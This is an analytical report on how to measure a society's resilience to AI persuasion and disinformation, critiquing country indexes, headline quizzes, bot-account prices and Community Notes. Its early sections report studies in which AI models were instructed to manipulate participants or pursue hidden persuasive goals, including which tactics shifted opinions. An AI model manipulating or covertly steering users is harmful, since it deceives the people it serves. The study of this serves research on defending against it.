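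Attackers adapt as well. In March 2022 the EU imposed sanctions on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik. Pamment has written a study of how the Kremlin got around the sanctions within the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, so a score that gave Europe credit for blocking the two outlets would have gone out of date almost at once. With an AI system, changing tactics can be as simple as changing the instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to supply information when the aim was to change political opinions, and to describe what each donation would achieve when the aim was to raise money. (This obstacle is not peculiar to persuasion, since hackers and would-be bioterrorists adapt too.)

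Finally, the effect of persuasion on society can't be found by adding up its effects on individuals. One deceived customer who empties an account does a bank no harm, but several thousand can ruin it, and the last customers to withdraw may be acting sensibly, because by then the danger is real. Averages can also hide an effect. If one campaign moves half the voters ten points to the left and another moves the other half ten points to the right, the average stays the same, although the country may be much more divided.

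### Measuring the strength of the attack

Most of these obstacles are smaller when researchers measure persuasion itself, because they can choose the message, randomly assign who receives it and keep it from a comparison group. DeepMind's study, one of the most careful attempts, consisted of nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India.

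Participants first rated their view from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with DeepMind's model Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a comparison group read cards that favored one side. The researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics in some conversations, and in others gave it a hidden goal but told it not to deceive. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or by giving up part of a bonus to donate, invest or buy something.

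The table compares the model with the cards. An odds ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. In finance, for example, 65 percent of people switched sides after the manipulative model argued against them, compared with 35 percent of those who read cards, an odds ratio of 3.44. A dagger marks results that could be due to chance.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
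|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Switched sides | Hidden goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79† |
| Held original view more strongly | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04† |
| Held original view more strongly | Hidden goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Committed money | Manipulate | 1.25† | 1.52 | 1.16† |
| Committed money | Hidden goal only | 1.25† | 1.38 | 1.02† |

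Compared with the cards, the model was far more effective in finance than in health, and King (2026) concludes in DeepMind's own summary, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, that success in one domain does not predict success in another. But the manipulative model strengthened the views of more participants in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent). Its odds ratio was lower in health because the cards did nearly as well there, at 58 percent, against 17 percent in finance, so the lower ratio does not show that people are more resilient about their health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have worked better because they looked like reviews by ordinary users. The ranking of the domains therefore depends on what the researchers compare the model with.

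Results from one country did not hold in another either. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In health and public policy, they were more likely to commit to an action or spend money, but fewer of them strengthened their original view. They therefore look less resilient if one counts actions but more resilient if one counts strengthened beliefs. The comparisons also pool people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so some of the gap may reflect a general readiness to sign or pay.

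An AI company could easily report how often its model uses manipulative tactics, but the figure would be a poor guide to how many minds the model changes. In the conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained at least one of the eight tactics when it was instructed to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the number of people who switched sides did not differ significantly between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging an outside group was associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when it was already failing to persuade. In the conversations about health, the manipulative version did change more minds, but the researchers did not count tactics there.

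Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Their four experiments, whose plans they published in advance, covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it in writing with either a human or an AI, and rated it again. The skilled human persuaders had time to prepare and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

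| Persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with a neutral chat (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

No human was more persuasive than the AI average once the researchers allowed for chance. The AI models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

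In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by 6.6 pence.

### Why a persuasion trial is not a resilience score

A persuasion trial tests individual people, who are only part of a society's defense, and the experimenters deliberately remove most of the rest. Similar tests of DNA screening software measure the defense itself, because the software is the defense. Hackenburg and colleagues paired strangers with a single partner for a median of 14 minutes. Nobody argued the other side, and the design included no friend to consult, newspaper to publish a correction or regulator to step in.

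In such a trial, an AI could shift the average resident by 13 points in each of two very different towns. In one, people talk things over with neighbors who disagree, and a local paper checks the claims going around. In the other, residents ask a chatbot, and the local paper has closed. The first town is surely better protected, but both get the same score.

Hackenburg and colleagues did follow up with their participants. In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. This is good news, but it is unclear whether people corrected their views or forgot the conversation. An effect that fades within months can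 still change a vote or get malicious code into a program if the decision comes soon after the conversation.

The trial also leaves out exposure. If one adult in a hundred had a conversation that moved them 13 points, national opinion would move by 0.13 points. If half the country had such conversations every week, nobody yet knows whether the effect would be very large or level off. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research and note that people's exposure to content varies far more than the content's persuasiveness.

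A small shift in beliefs is not always a good sign. A population that ignored everything it heard would show no shift, but it would also ignore a true warning about an epidemic. Researchers try to account for this by testing discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones.

### How collective judgment could decline

Persuasion may be only part of the threat. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could damage a society's ability to form accurate beliefs and reason well. One is persuasion and manipulation, which covers both deliberate misuse and accidental harms, such as chatbots that flatter their users. The others are cognitive offloading and feedback loops.

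Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports the two effects in its title and presents them as evidence that sustained use of AI could gradually push people out of decisions. But these effects concern individuals, and it is still a hypothesis that they extend to a whole society. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) describes how a society might come to depend on AI as an intermediary that processes its information.

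Feedback loops arise when people and AI systems learn from each other's output. For example, one AI system reports news, and others take in the report and spread it. Yang and colleagues argue that such loops already make ideas more alike.

When people rely on the same source, the group can become less accurate even if each person becomes more accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all ask the same AI, which is right 70 percent of the time, and adopt its answer. Testing them individually would show an improvement, but the majority is now right only 70 percent of the time.

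Yang and colleagues expect the three mechanisms to strengthen one another. For instance, someone who has stopped checking claims is presumably easier to persuade. They also think AI could greatly improve how people form beliefs, but not by default. Measurement would be hardest if, as they suggest may happen, feedback loops first made ideas more alike and later split society into groups that share very little. A measure of collective decline would then have to detect both too little disagreement and too much, and nobody has established how much disagreement a healthy society has.

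## Country indexes of resilience to disinformation

Several organizations score countries on their resilience to disinformation, although nobody has settled what such a score should measure. Most build a composite index, a single number made by rescaling, weighting and adding several indicators. These indexes can distinguish countries at opposite ends of the scale, such as Denmark and Kosovo, but they are much less reliable for countries in the middle. There is hardly any evidence that a high score predicts how a country will cope with a real disinformation campaign.

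### How a composite index is built

To score countries on trust, media freedom and education, a researcher first chooses an indicator for each. The indicator for trust might be the share of people who say that most others can be trusted. The indicators come in different units, so the researcher then converts them to a common scale. One method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest in proportion. If trust runs from 20 to 60 percent, a country at 40 percent scores 50. That score depends on which other countries are included. If a country at 10 percent is added, the score of the country at 40 percent rises to 60, even though trust there hasn't changed.

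The builder then decides how much each indicator should count, multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights:

score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Here are two imaginary countries:

| Country | Trust | Media freedom | Education | Score with equal weights | Score with trust counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 60 | 63.3 | 70.0 |
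| B | 50 | 80 | 70 | 66.7 | 62.5 |

B is ahead with equal weights, and A is ahead if trust counts double. They tie when trust counts 1.25 times as much as each of the others, so a small disagreement about the weight of trust decides which country looks more resilient. A statistician could estimate the weights instead of choosing them if there were a good record of how much damage manipulation had done in each country, but there would then be much less need for an index.

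Adding indicator scores also lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. This is reasonable for some pairs of indicators but doubtful for others. For example, good schools may not help much where the government controls the news.

### What the indexes have in common and where they part

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, has compared ten published indexes. In *Resilience and vulnerability to misinformation and disinformation in political information environments* (2026), Esser, Solis, Chan and twelve co-authors find that most of the ten rely on structural, perceptual or behavioral proxies, which are measurable substitutes for what one wants to know. Press laws would be a structural proxy, trust in the news a perceptual one, and news habits a behavioral one.

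Esser and colleagues therefore advise reading the scores as "comparative diagnostics" rather than as estimates of how much disinformation a country has. They also find that the indexes differ in their theories, methods and the parts of the information environment they emphasize, so they warn against overinterpreting rankings and often recommend using several indexes together. Two of the reviewers, Frank Esser and Jonathan Solis, have each helped build such an index, and IPIE's Scientific Panel on Indexing the Information Environment also has the task of proposing its own framework.

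Two indexes can rank the same country very differently. *Standing Firm?* (Choo and Solis, 2023) scored 17 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia on how well their media systems handle foreign influence. Georgia had the highest average for 2010 to 2020, at 67 out of 100, but it came last in the 2023 Media Literacy Index, which covers 41 European countries. Among the nine countries that appear in both indexes, Georgia ranks first in one and last in the other.

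Both results could be right. The dates differ, and Choo and Solis credit Georgia for things such as the variety and professionalism of its media, while the Media Literacy Index gives heavy weight to school test scores, which are low in Georgia. A funder looking for the most vulnerable countries would still draw opposite conclusions from the two.

Choo and Solis took plain averages to avoid choosing weights, but their method still gives some indicators more weight than others. Of their 58 indicators, 25 describe the audience, 10 describe journalists and media companies, and 23 describe institutions. They averaged the indicators in stages until each group had one score, then averaged the three scores. Each group therefore counts for a third, and an indicator about journalists and media companies counts on average two and a half times as much as one about the audience, only because that group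 has fewer indicators.

Other organizations ask experts. IREX's *Vibrant Information Barometer 2024* (2024) draws on panels with more than 225 professionals from the media, civil society, law and other fields. The Disinformation Resilience Index, described by the Czech research institute AMO, combines desk research with interviews. Experts can consider things that no dataset covers, such as a newspaper owner's quiet deal with a minister. However, one country's panel may grade more harshly than another's, and neither can see how the other grades.

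### The Media Literacy Index

Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026) is worth examining closely because its weights and nearly all its inputs are public. Its eight indicators fall into four groups. Media freedom carries 40 percent of the weight, split between scores from Freedom House and Reporters Without Borders. Education carries 45 percent, most of it from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Trust in other people carries 10 percent, and online political participation carries the remaining 5.

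Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands tie for first place with 71 points each, and Kosovo is last with 16. Comparing Belgium, in 12th place, with Ukraine, in 29th, shows how much depends on the weights. The group scores below are derived from the published figures.

| Group | Weight | Belgium | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media freedom | 40% | 68 | 30 |
| Education | 45% | 59 | 38 |
| Trust in others | 10% | 52 | 46 |
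| Online participation | 5% | 12 | 80 |
| Published score | | 60 | 38 |
| Score if all four groups counted equally | | 48 | 48 |

With equal weights, the 22-point gap disappears and Ukraine moves slightly ahead. This is an extreme test, because hardly anyone would count online participation as heavily as press freedom. It doesn't change the top and bottom of the table, where Finland scores 73 and Kosovo 25.

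Because the index adds its component scores together, high scores on some measures can hide low scores on others. Turkey scores zero, the minimum, on both measures of media freedom, yet it ranks above five countries with a freer press on both measures because its pupils do better on tests and many more of its people enroll in higher education. Greece gets the top score for higher education with an enrollment rate of 167 percent. The rate can exceed 100 percent because it divides the number of students of all ages by the number of people of normal student age. Greece's rate probably reflects how long Greeks stay enrolled more than how well they judge the news.

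Some of the inputs have worse problems. Freedom House has not published its press freedom score since 2017, so a fifth of the 2026 index relies on data that predates ChatGPT. The PISA figures appear to contain a clerical error. Luxembourg did not take part in the 2022 test, and several countries listed after it alphabetically have a neighboring entry's results. Montenegro has the Netherlands' reading score of 459 instead of its own 405, and the Netherlands has New Zealand's 501.

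This affects the two biggest improvements in the table. Montenegro rose by 12 points between 2023 and 2026, and Open Society Institute – Sofia wonders whether the country can sustain its progress. With its own test results, Montenegro would score about 33, one point more than in 2023. The Netherlands would score about 65 and not share first place.

The order of tied countries also looks accidental. Finland had led the index since 2017, and the 2026 edition reports that it slipped to second place by a minimal margin. But all eight groups of tied countries in the table are listed alphabetically, so Denmark may be first because its name comes before Finland's.

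The index's inputs are public, which is a merit because anyone can find these faults. Its makers describe their indicators as predictors of media literacy, "if not media literacy itself", and warn that people often seek out information that confirms what they already think, whatever their education. This caution tends to get lost when others describe the index. For example, a speaker quoted by openparliament.ca (2024) told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it "measures a country's resilience to disinformation".

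Open Society Institute – Sofia compares the scores with two outcomes that resilience ought to produce. In countries with high scores, more people tend to see Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to their own security, and fewer avoid the news. In Bulgaria, which ranks 34th, 63 percent say they sometimes or often avoid it, compared with roughly 30 percent or less in most of the top countries.

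Neither comparison is a strong test. Concern about Russia depends on geography and history as well as propaganda. Georgia, Albania and Kosovo, for example, score badly but are very worried about Russia. Avoiding the news may also be sensible where the news is bad, and the index itself suggests that controlled and deteriorating media could be the cause.

### When trust is a weakness

Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst (2020) built the framework that researchers have examined most closely. Their paper, *Resilience to Online Disinformation*, proposes seven features of a country that make false stories more or less likely to spread. Two are political: polarization and populist communication. Four concern the media: trust in the news, the strength of public broadcasters, how far people share the same news sources, and how many get their news from social media. The last is the size of the advertising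 market, since a large market makes false stories more profitable.

They applied it to 18 Western democracies and used a statistical procedure to group similar countries. One group, which included Northern Europe, had high resilience. Polarized Southern European countries had low resilience, and so did the United States, which stood apart from the other countries because of its low trust, high polarization and fragmented audience.

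*Disinformation Resilience in Backsliding Democracies* (2025) tested the framework on Czechia, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. All four countries landed in the lower half, which seemed plausible. But the framework counts trust in the media as a strength, even though trusting media that spread propaganda makes people easier to mislead. Poland had the highest trust in the media of the four. Yet under the Law and Justice party, which governed until December 2023, its state broadcaster had become widely seen on the left as a channel for party propaganda, and independent journalism had declined more steeply than in Czechia or Slovakia.

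The indicator for shared news sources had a similar flaw. A country normally scores better on it if many people watch the same channel. Hungary deserved its good score because about 60 percent of Hungarians got news from RTL Klub, a foreign-funded broadcaster that stressed its independence from the government. But Hungary would have scored just as well if the same people had watched the state broadcaster, even though they would have been much worse informed.

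The study therefore added measures of civil society and media capture, meaning political control over news outlets. Under the revised framework, Slovakia ranked as the most resilient of the four countries and Hungary as the least. When the study applied this framework to the original Western countries, it again found that the value of trust depended on how captured the media were.

This convincingly corrects how people should read trust scores, but it is weaker evidence that the new ranking is right, because the researchers chose their additions after seeing which results looked wrong. Slovakia's first place is also surprising given the study's own account of the country, where people often use websites that carry disinformation, friendly attitudes to Russia make Russian disinformation harder to recognize, and a government elected in 2023 has purged the public broadcaster. The ranking shows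 that Slovakia did well on the chosen conditions, but it doesn't measure whether Slovaks resisted the disinformation that reached them.

Labarre (2025), in *Epistemic Vulnerability*, used surveys to score 20 Western democracies on how often people think they encounter disinformation, how much they distrust professional news media, and whether they feel unable to tell true from false. According to the project's *Data Sources*, a country's score is the sum of the three measures, each expressed as the number of standard deviations by which the country differs from the average. A country one standard deviation above average on each measure scores 3, and a country that is average on all three scores 0.

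Northern Europe again looks resilient, while the United States, Spain and Eastern Europe look vulnerable. Vulnerability is lower where more people watch public television and where there are more political parties, and higher where populism and ideological polarization are strong. These results agree with earlier classifications of media systems, which is encouraging, but this index and the framework of Humprecht and colleagues both include media trust, so some agreement is to be expected. The American and European figures for disorientation also come from different surveys with different sets of answers.

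The larger problem is that people are poor at noticing when someone has misinformed them, as Hackenburg and colleagues found. Citizens who believed everything a lying state broadcaster told them would report little disinformation, high trust and no confusion, so their country would get an excellent score. A country's score might fall if its citizens learned to spot false stories and so reported more of them.

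One approach is to measure what people can do. OSCE (2026) describes a pilot index for Serbia that combines individuals' ability to find and evaluate information with the conditions around them. It covers only Serbia so far, so it can't yet be used to compare people there with people in other countries.

### RESIST and the case against a single score

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the European Union, has tried to avoid rankings. Its *Strengthening societal resilience to disinformation in Europe* sets out a method called RESIST, which covers five policy areas: education, the media environment, media and information literacy, youth participation, and culture. Each area gets three separate assessments, called tiers.

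| Tier | What it asks | Where the answers come from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What conditions does the country start from? | Existing statistics, such as test scores, youth unemployment and media risk ratings |
| 2 | What laws, policies and funding are in place? | One questionnaire per country, filled in by the authorities |
| 3 | How do these work in practice? | Questionnaires for civil society groups and practitioners |

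Scores run from 1 to 5. The method keeps the tiers separate, and its main output is the comparison between them. If a government gives itself a 5 for media literacy policy and the teachers and charities who are supposed to benefit give it a 2, the policy has probably gone mostly unimplemented.

Separate scores for each tier are much more useful to a funder than an average. A country that scores 2 for its starting conditions, 5 for its policies and 2 for practice has the same average, 3, as a country that scores 3 for each. In the first country, money for drafting another strategy would almost certainly be wasted, while money for training teachers might do a lot of good. The second country has no such obvious place to start. Separate scores also make it harder for a government to hide poor practice by passing laws.

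Without a single headline score, a foundation can't tell its board that resilience rose from 52 to 58, or rank ten countries and fund the bottom three. It also can't compare the results with a figure such as the share of DNA orders screened. The Council of Europe accepts these limits deliberately, partly because a country near a hostile power may face far more disinformation through no fault of its own. *What cannot be measured still must be managed*, a short paper on resilience indicators in general, gives another reason for this choice. It warns that a well-meant indicator can create perverse incentives, as some have in education, criminal justice and health, and suggests that combining several indicators reduces the risk.

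RESIST gives no final score, but within each tier it still averages answers into a score for each policy area, so someone still had to judge that, for example, the share of businesses in the cultural sector belongs in a measure of resilience to disinformation. The authorities grade themselves in the second tier, and the third relies on whoever answers the questionnaire. Those respondents may include groups that depend on government grants. The method also leaves out security and elections, where some of the most damaging manipulation occurs.

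RESIST is too new to have a track record. According to the Council of Europe's *Piloting the RESIST Methodology* (2026), several countries tried it in May and June 2026, and the organizers plan to pair countries afterwards to learn from one another. RESIST does not rank countries, but that will matter little if these exchanges change what governments do.

### How a preparedness index fared against a real pandemic

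None of these indexes has faced a clear test of predictive validity, meaning whether a measure forecasts the outcomes it should, but the Global Health Security Index has. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, and COVID-19 appeared within about two months. The index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and their wider political and social risks. The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

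The United States went on to record more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. Aitken and colleagues reported in 2020 that countries with higher scores on the index had recorded more cases and deaths, not fewer.

Much of that pattern came from the outcome data. Countries with high scores tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who are far more likely to die of COVID-19. They also count deaths more completely. If one country has 1,000 deaths and records 950, while another has 2,000 and records 400, the first appears to have more than twice as many deaths as the second, although it had half as many.

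Bollyky and colleagues (2022), in *The Lancet*, compared 177 countries more carefully, up to September 2021. They used estimates of total infections instead of official counts and adjusted for differences such as age. The index still had no meaningful association with how many people caught the virus or with what share of the infected died. But countries where people had more trust in the government and in one another had fewer infections, and among the richer countries where vaccines were widely available, those with more trust had higher vaccination rates. The researchers calculated that, if the association were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust between people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 percent. Doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 percent.

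These are large effects, but both "ifs" matter, because countries with high trust also differ from others in many other ways.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, defended the index by comparing its scores with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which include those that officials never attributed to the virus. After adjusting for age structure, they found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. Some of them had worked on the index and so had a stake in the result, but excess deaths are a good measure of a pandemic's toll, and the age adjustment is clearly right. In a separate article that year, Nuzzo and Ledesma treated the United States as an exception that had the capacity to respond but used it badly.

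Under-reporting can't fully explain the remaining disagreement between the two sides, since Bollyky and colleagues had also tried to correct for it. They looked at infections and the fatality rate separately, while Ledesma and colleagues looked at the total toll. It seems most likely that the index reflected countries' capacities to some extent, but much less whether leaders would use them or citizens would cooperate.

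Researchers could have this dispute only because there were deaths to count. They could correct the count, argue about the correction and test the index again. There is no outcome measure like excess deaths for testing a disinformation index, so one that ranked countries backwards could go on being published for years.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, trusting people were more likely to follow advice on distancing and vaccines. That advice was mostly sound, so the pandemic is also not a reason to simply give trust more weight. The Polish case shows what can happen when a trusted source misleads people, and a country that readily believed a persuasive AI would be in the same position.

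## Direct tests of resilience in people, platforms and institutions

Trust, press freedom and schooling are at best causes of resilience. Researchers can look for resilience more directly by testing whether people can tell true claims from false ones, tracking what manipulators pay for fake accounts, timing how quickly corrections appear, or watching officials handle a simulated crisis. Some of these methods measure their specific targets well, but nobody has shown that any of them predicts how a society would cope with a serious persuasion campaign.

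They are still an improvement on common practice. The OECD report *Facts not Fakes* describes a Dutch media literacy network of more than 1,000 member organizations, whose core partners evaluate its work partly by surveying members' satisfaction. The OECD also found that in 2018, 47 percent of 15-year-olds in its member countries said that school had taught them to detect subjective or biased information. Neither kind of survey measures whether anyone has become harder to fool.

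### Telling true headlines from false ones

The Misinformation Susceptibility Test is a quiz in which people label 20 headlines, half of them fake, as real or fake. It takes about two minutes. In *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)*, Maertens, Götz and colleagues (2023) took the real headlines from reliable news outlets and had GPT-2, an early language model, write the fake ones. Expert reviewers and statistical checks then cut 413 candidates to 20. Guessing would give an average score of 10. The median was 14 in a sample of 3,479 Americans matched to the population by age and gender, and 13 in a similar British sample.

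The quiz also produces separate scores for real and fake headlines, because people can get better at rejecting fake news just by rejecting more of everything. Suppose a school tests its pupils before and after a course on media literacy:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines accepted | 70% | 60% |
| False headlines accepted | 40% | 25% |
| Discernment (the difference) | 30 points | 35 points |
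| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Bias toward answering "false" (*c*) | −0.14 | 0.21 |

The pupils' belief in false headlines fell by 15 points, but their discernment rose by only 5 because they also came to trust true headlines less.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which separates skill from suspicion. It assumes that every headline seems plausible to some degree, that true ones seem more plausible on average, and that a person accepts whatever passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the average plausibility of true and false headlines, and bias describes where the threshold lies. If *H* is the share of true headlines accepted, *F* is the share of false ones accepted, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, then:

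*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Before the course, *z*(0.70) is 0.524 and *z*(0.40) is −0.253, which gives a sensitivity of 0.78 and a bias of −0.14, a slight lean toward believing headlines. Afterward, sensitivity is 0.93 and the bias is toward disbelief. If the course had moved the threshold by the same amount without improving sensitivity, belief in false headlines would still have dropped from 40 to about 27 percent, so most of the 15-point improvement comes from added suspicion.

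The pupils now judge false headlines correctly 15 percentage points more often and true ones 10 points less often. They therefore make fewer mistakes overall only if more than 40 percent of the headlines they see are false, and few people see a share that high.

Maertens and colleagues tested 421 American players of *Bad News*, an online game that teaches people to recognize manipulation techniques. On a short quiz, players caught about 7 percentage points more of the fake headlines after the game but recognized about 4 points fewer of the real ones. The gain in overall discernment could have been due to chance. The players were volunteers who already scored well, and the study had no comparison group. Still, two of the researchers had created the game, so they had no motive to find an unfavorable result.

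Making people more suspicious is a poor goal. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People were already better at recognizing false news as false than true news as true, so there is more to gain from raising belief in true news.

But training need not make people cynical. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave some of their 749 American participants a briefing on common persuasion strategies, with a reminder that using one doesn't make a claim false. Belief in true claims stayed the same. The gap between people's ratings of true and false claims grew by only 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could be chance. The likelihood of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76 to 80 percent, a narrowly significant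 gain. The researchers had named the first measure as their main one in advance, so they reported no significant average gain, but a sponsor who hadn't committed to a measure could have reported the second as the main result.

The choice of participants matters even more than the choice of score. Researchers later analyzed quiz results from 66,242 people in 24 countries, reached through press releases, social media and word of mouth, according to PsyPost's *Gen Z and conservatives show higher misinformation susceptibility, large-scale study finds*. ASIS International's *Who is Most Susceptible to False or Misleading News?* reports that Finland came first with an average of 17.77 and the United States fifth with 17.64, with the caveat that the quiz exists only in English. The matched sample of Americans had averaged 14, so the difference between American volunteers and more typical Americans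 was more than 25 times the difference between the United States and Finland.

The studies also disagree about education, the most heavily weighted component of the Media Literacy Index. Less educated volunteers did worse in the 24-country study, according to the University of British Columbia. But *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 31 experiments with 11,561 Americans, found that education had no significant effect on the ability to tell true from false, according to the Max Planck Society's *Educated but easily fooled?* The meta-analysis deserves more weight because its participants, unlike the volunteers, were not recruited through publicity for a quiz about fake news, though it covers only one country.

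Scores depend on which headlines are used, too. In the American samples, quiz scores correlated at 0.54 with one other set of test items and at only 0.26 with another. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic* (Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues, 2026) found that performance varied with the topic in a representative sample of 3,025 Italians. In *Susceptibility to misinformation is consistent across question framings and response modes*, a study of 2,622 Americans, partisanship and a preference for one's own side explained quiz scores better than analytical thinking did.

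A school could inflate its pupils' scores by drilling them on the 20 published headlines. Secret headlines that change every year would prevent this but make results harder to compare across years. No list of headlines can test whether someone would resist a patient AI that argues with carefully chosen facts.

The OECD's PISA test may come closer. Its 2029 round will test media and AI literacy in simulated environments that include social media and generative AI tools. The OECD published a first draft of the framework, *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026), early in 2026. In April it hired the Australian Council for Educational Research to run the round in more than 90 countries and economies. The technical standards were due for approval in October.

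This will be by far the largest direct test of its kind, and students might learn something useful if teachers copy its realistic simulation in class. But the results will probably not appear until 2030, and they will cover only teenagers. Media and AI literacy is also the round's "innovative domain", an extra subject tested alongside reading, mathematics and science. The extra subject has changed from round to round, so a country that does badly in 2029 may never get a second score to show whether its reforms worked.

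### The price of a fake account

Most online platforms send a code to a phone number before they open an account. Vendors with racks of thousands of SIM cards receive these codes in bulk and sell them to anyone who wants fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI) tracks what they charge. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the study behind it, covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The index's software collects prices and stock every day from a few large vendors, and its averages give more weight to prices for larger stocks, according to COTSI's *Methodology*.

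The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia in the year to July 2025. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study and helped create the headline quiz, says the need for a phone number creates "a choke point". This measure of manipulation is precise because verifications, like DNA orders, pass through a chokepoint where they are easy to count.

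A high price can be good or bad news, because prices rise both when a government shuts down SIM farms and when more people want to run influence campaigns. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose an average of 12 percent on Telegram and 15 percent on WhatsApp, where users can see which country an account's number comes from. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram, where a Russian account can pass as American. They think demand caused the increases. Sales figures would help test this, since a rise in demand should increase sales while a crackdown should reduce them, but the index records only what vendors have in stock.

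Accounts may also be too cheap for their price to matter. Researchers have described a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold conversations. Verifying all of them would cost $114 at X's average price of 10 cents. At Japan's average price, it would cost about $5,600, which might deter a petty fraudster but not a government. State operators often have their own infrastructure, so they may never appear in the market. An AI that persuades people through an ordinary chatbot doesn't need fake accounts.

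Vendors would struggle to manipulate the index for long, but a government could improve its own score without making its citizens safer. After Russia banned third-party registrations, vendors stopped selling Russian numbers, though vendors in Russia could still sell numbers from other countries. A government could also demand photo identification for every SIM card, as Japan and Australia do. That would raise the price of manipulation but also make it harder for dissidents to speak anonymously.

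The number of fake accounts is an even worse guide to influence than their price. In August 2026, X announced that it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, of which only about 200 had posted against AI data centers (TechRadar, *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm*).

### Corrections and the spread of campaigns

A society that cannot prevent falsehoods may still correct them quickly. The best data on correction speed come from Community Notes, a program on X in which volunteers propose notes on misleading posts and rate one another's proposals. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that the first helpful note arrived a median of 15.3 hours after the post. The mean was 65.7 hours, because some notes took many days.

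*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found reposts fell by 46 percent once a note was attached. The number of reposts prevented depends on when the note appears. If a post would have had 1,000 reposts, a note prevents about 92 if it appears after the first 800, and about 322 if it appears after the first 300.

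AI has increased the supply of notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on the program for X's parent company, report that the daily number of helpful notes has grown by 86 percent since AI writers joined in September 2025. By September 2026, six accounts run by X were writing 55 percent of all helpful notes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Human ratings haven't kept up. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) found that between late 2025 and early 2026 the number of proposed notes grew by 59 percent while ratings per note fell by 35 percent. These figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3 percent. Some 88 percent of notes never get a verdict, and DiResta writes that this share has barely changed in three years.

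A count of helpful notes can therefore rise for reasons that have little to do with resilience. X's software predicts which posts are likely to earn a helpful note and skips the others. This saves volunteers time, but on the largest list of candidate posts it also discarded about a quarter of those that human writers managed to correct. A platform that cared only about the count would have reason to correct obvious fakes and avoid contested claims, which is a small streetlight effect. Outsiders can also distort the count. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) warns that even a few bad raters can keep helpful notes from appearing.

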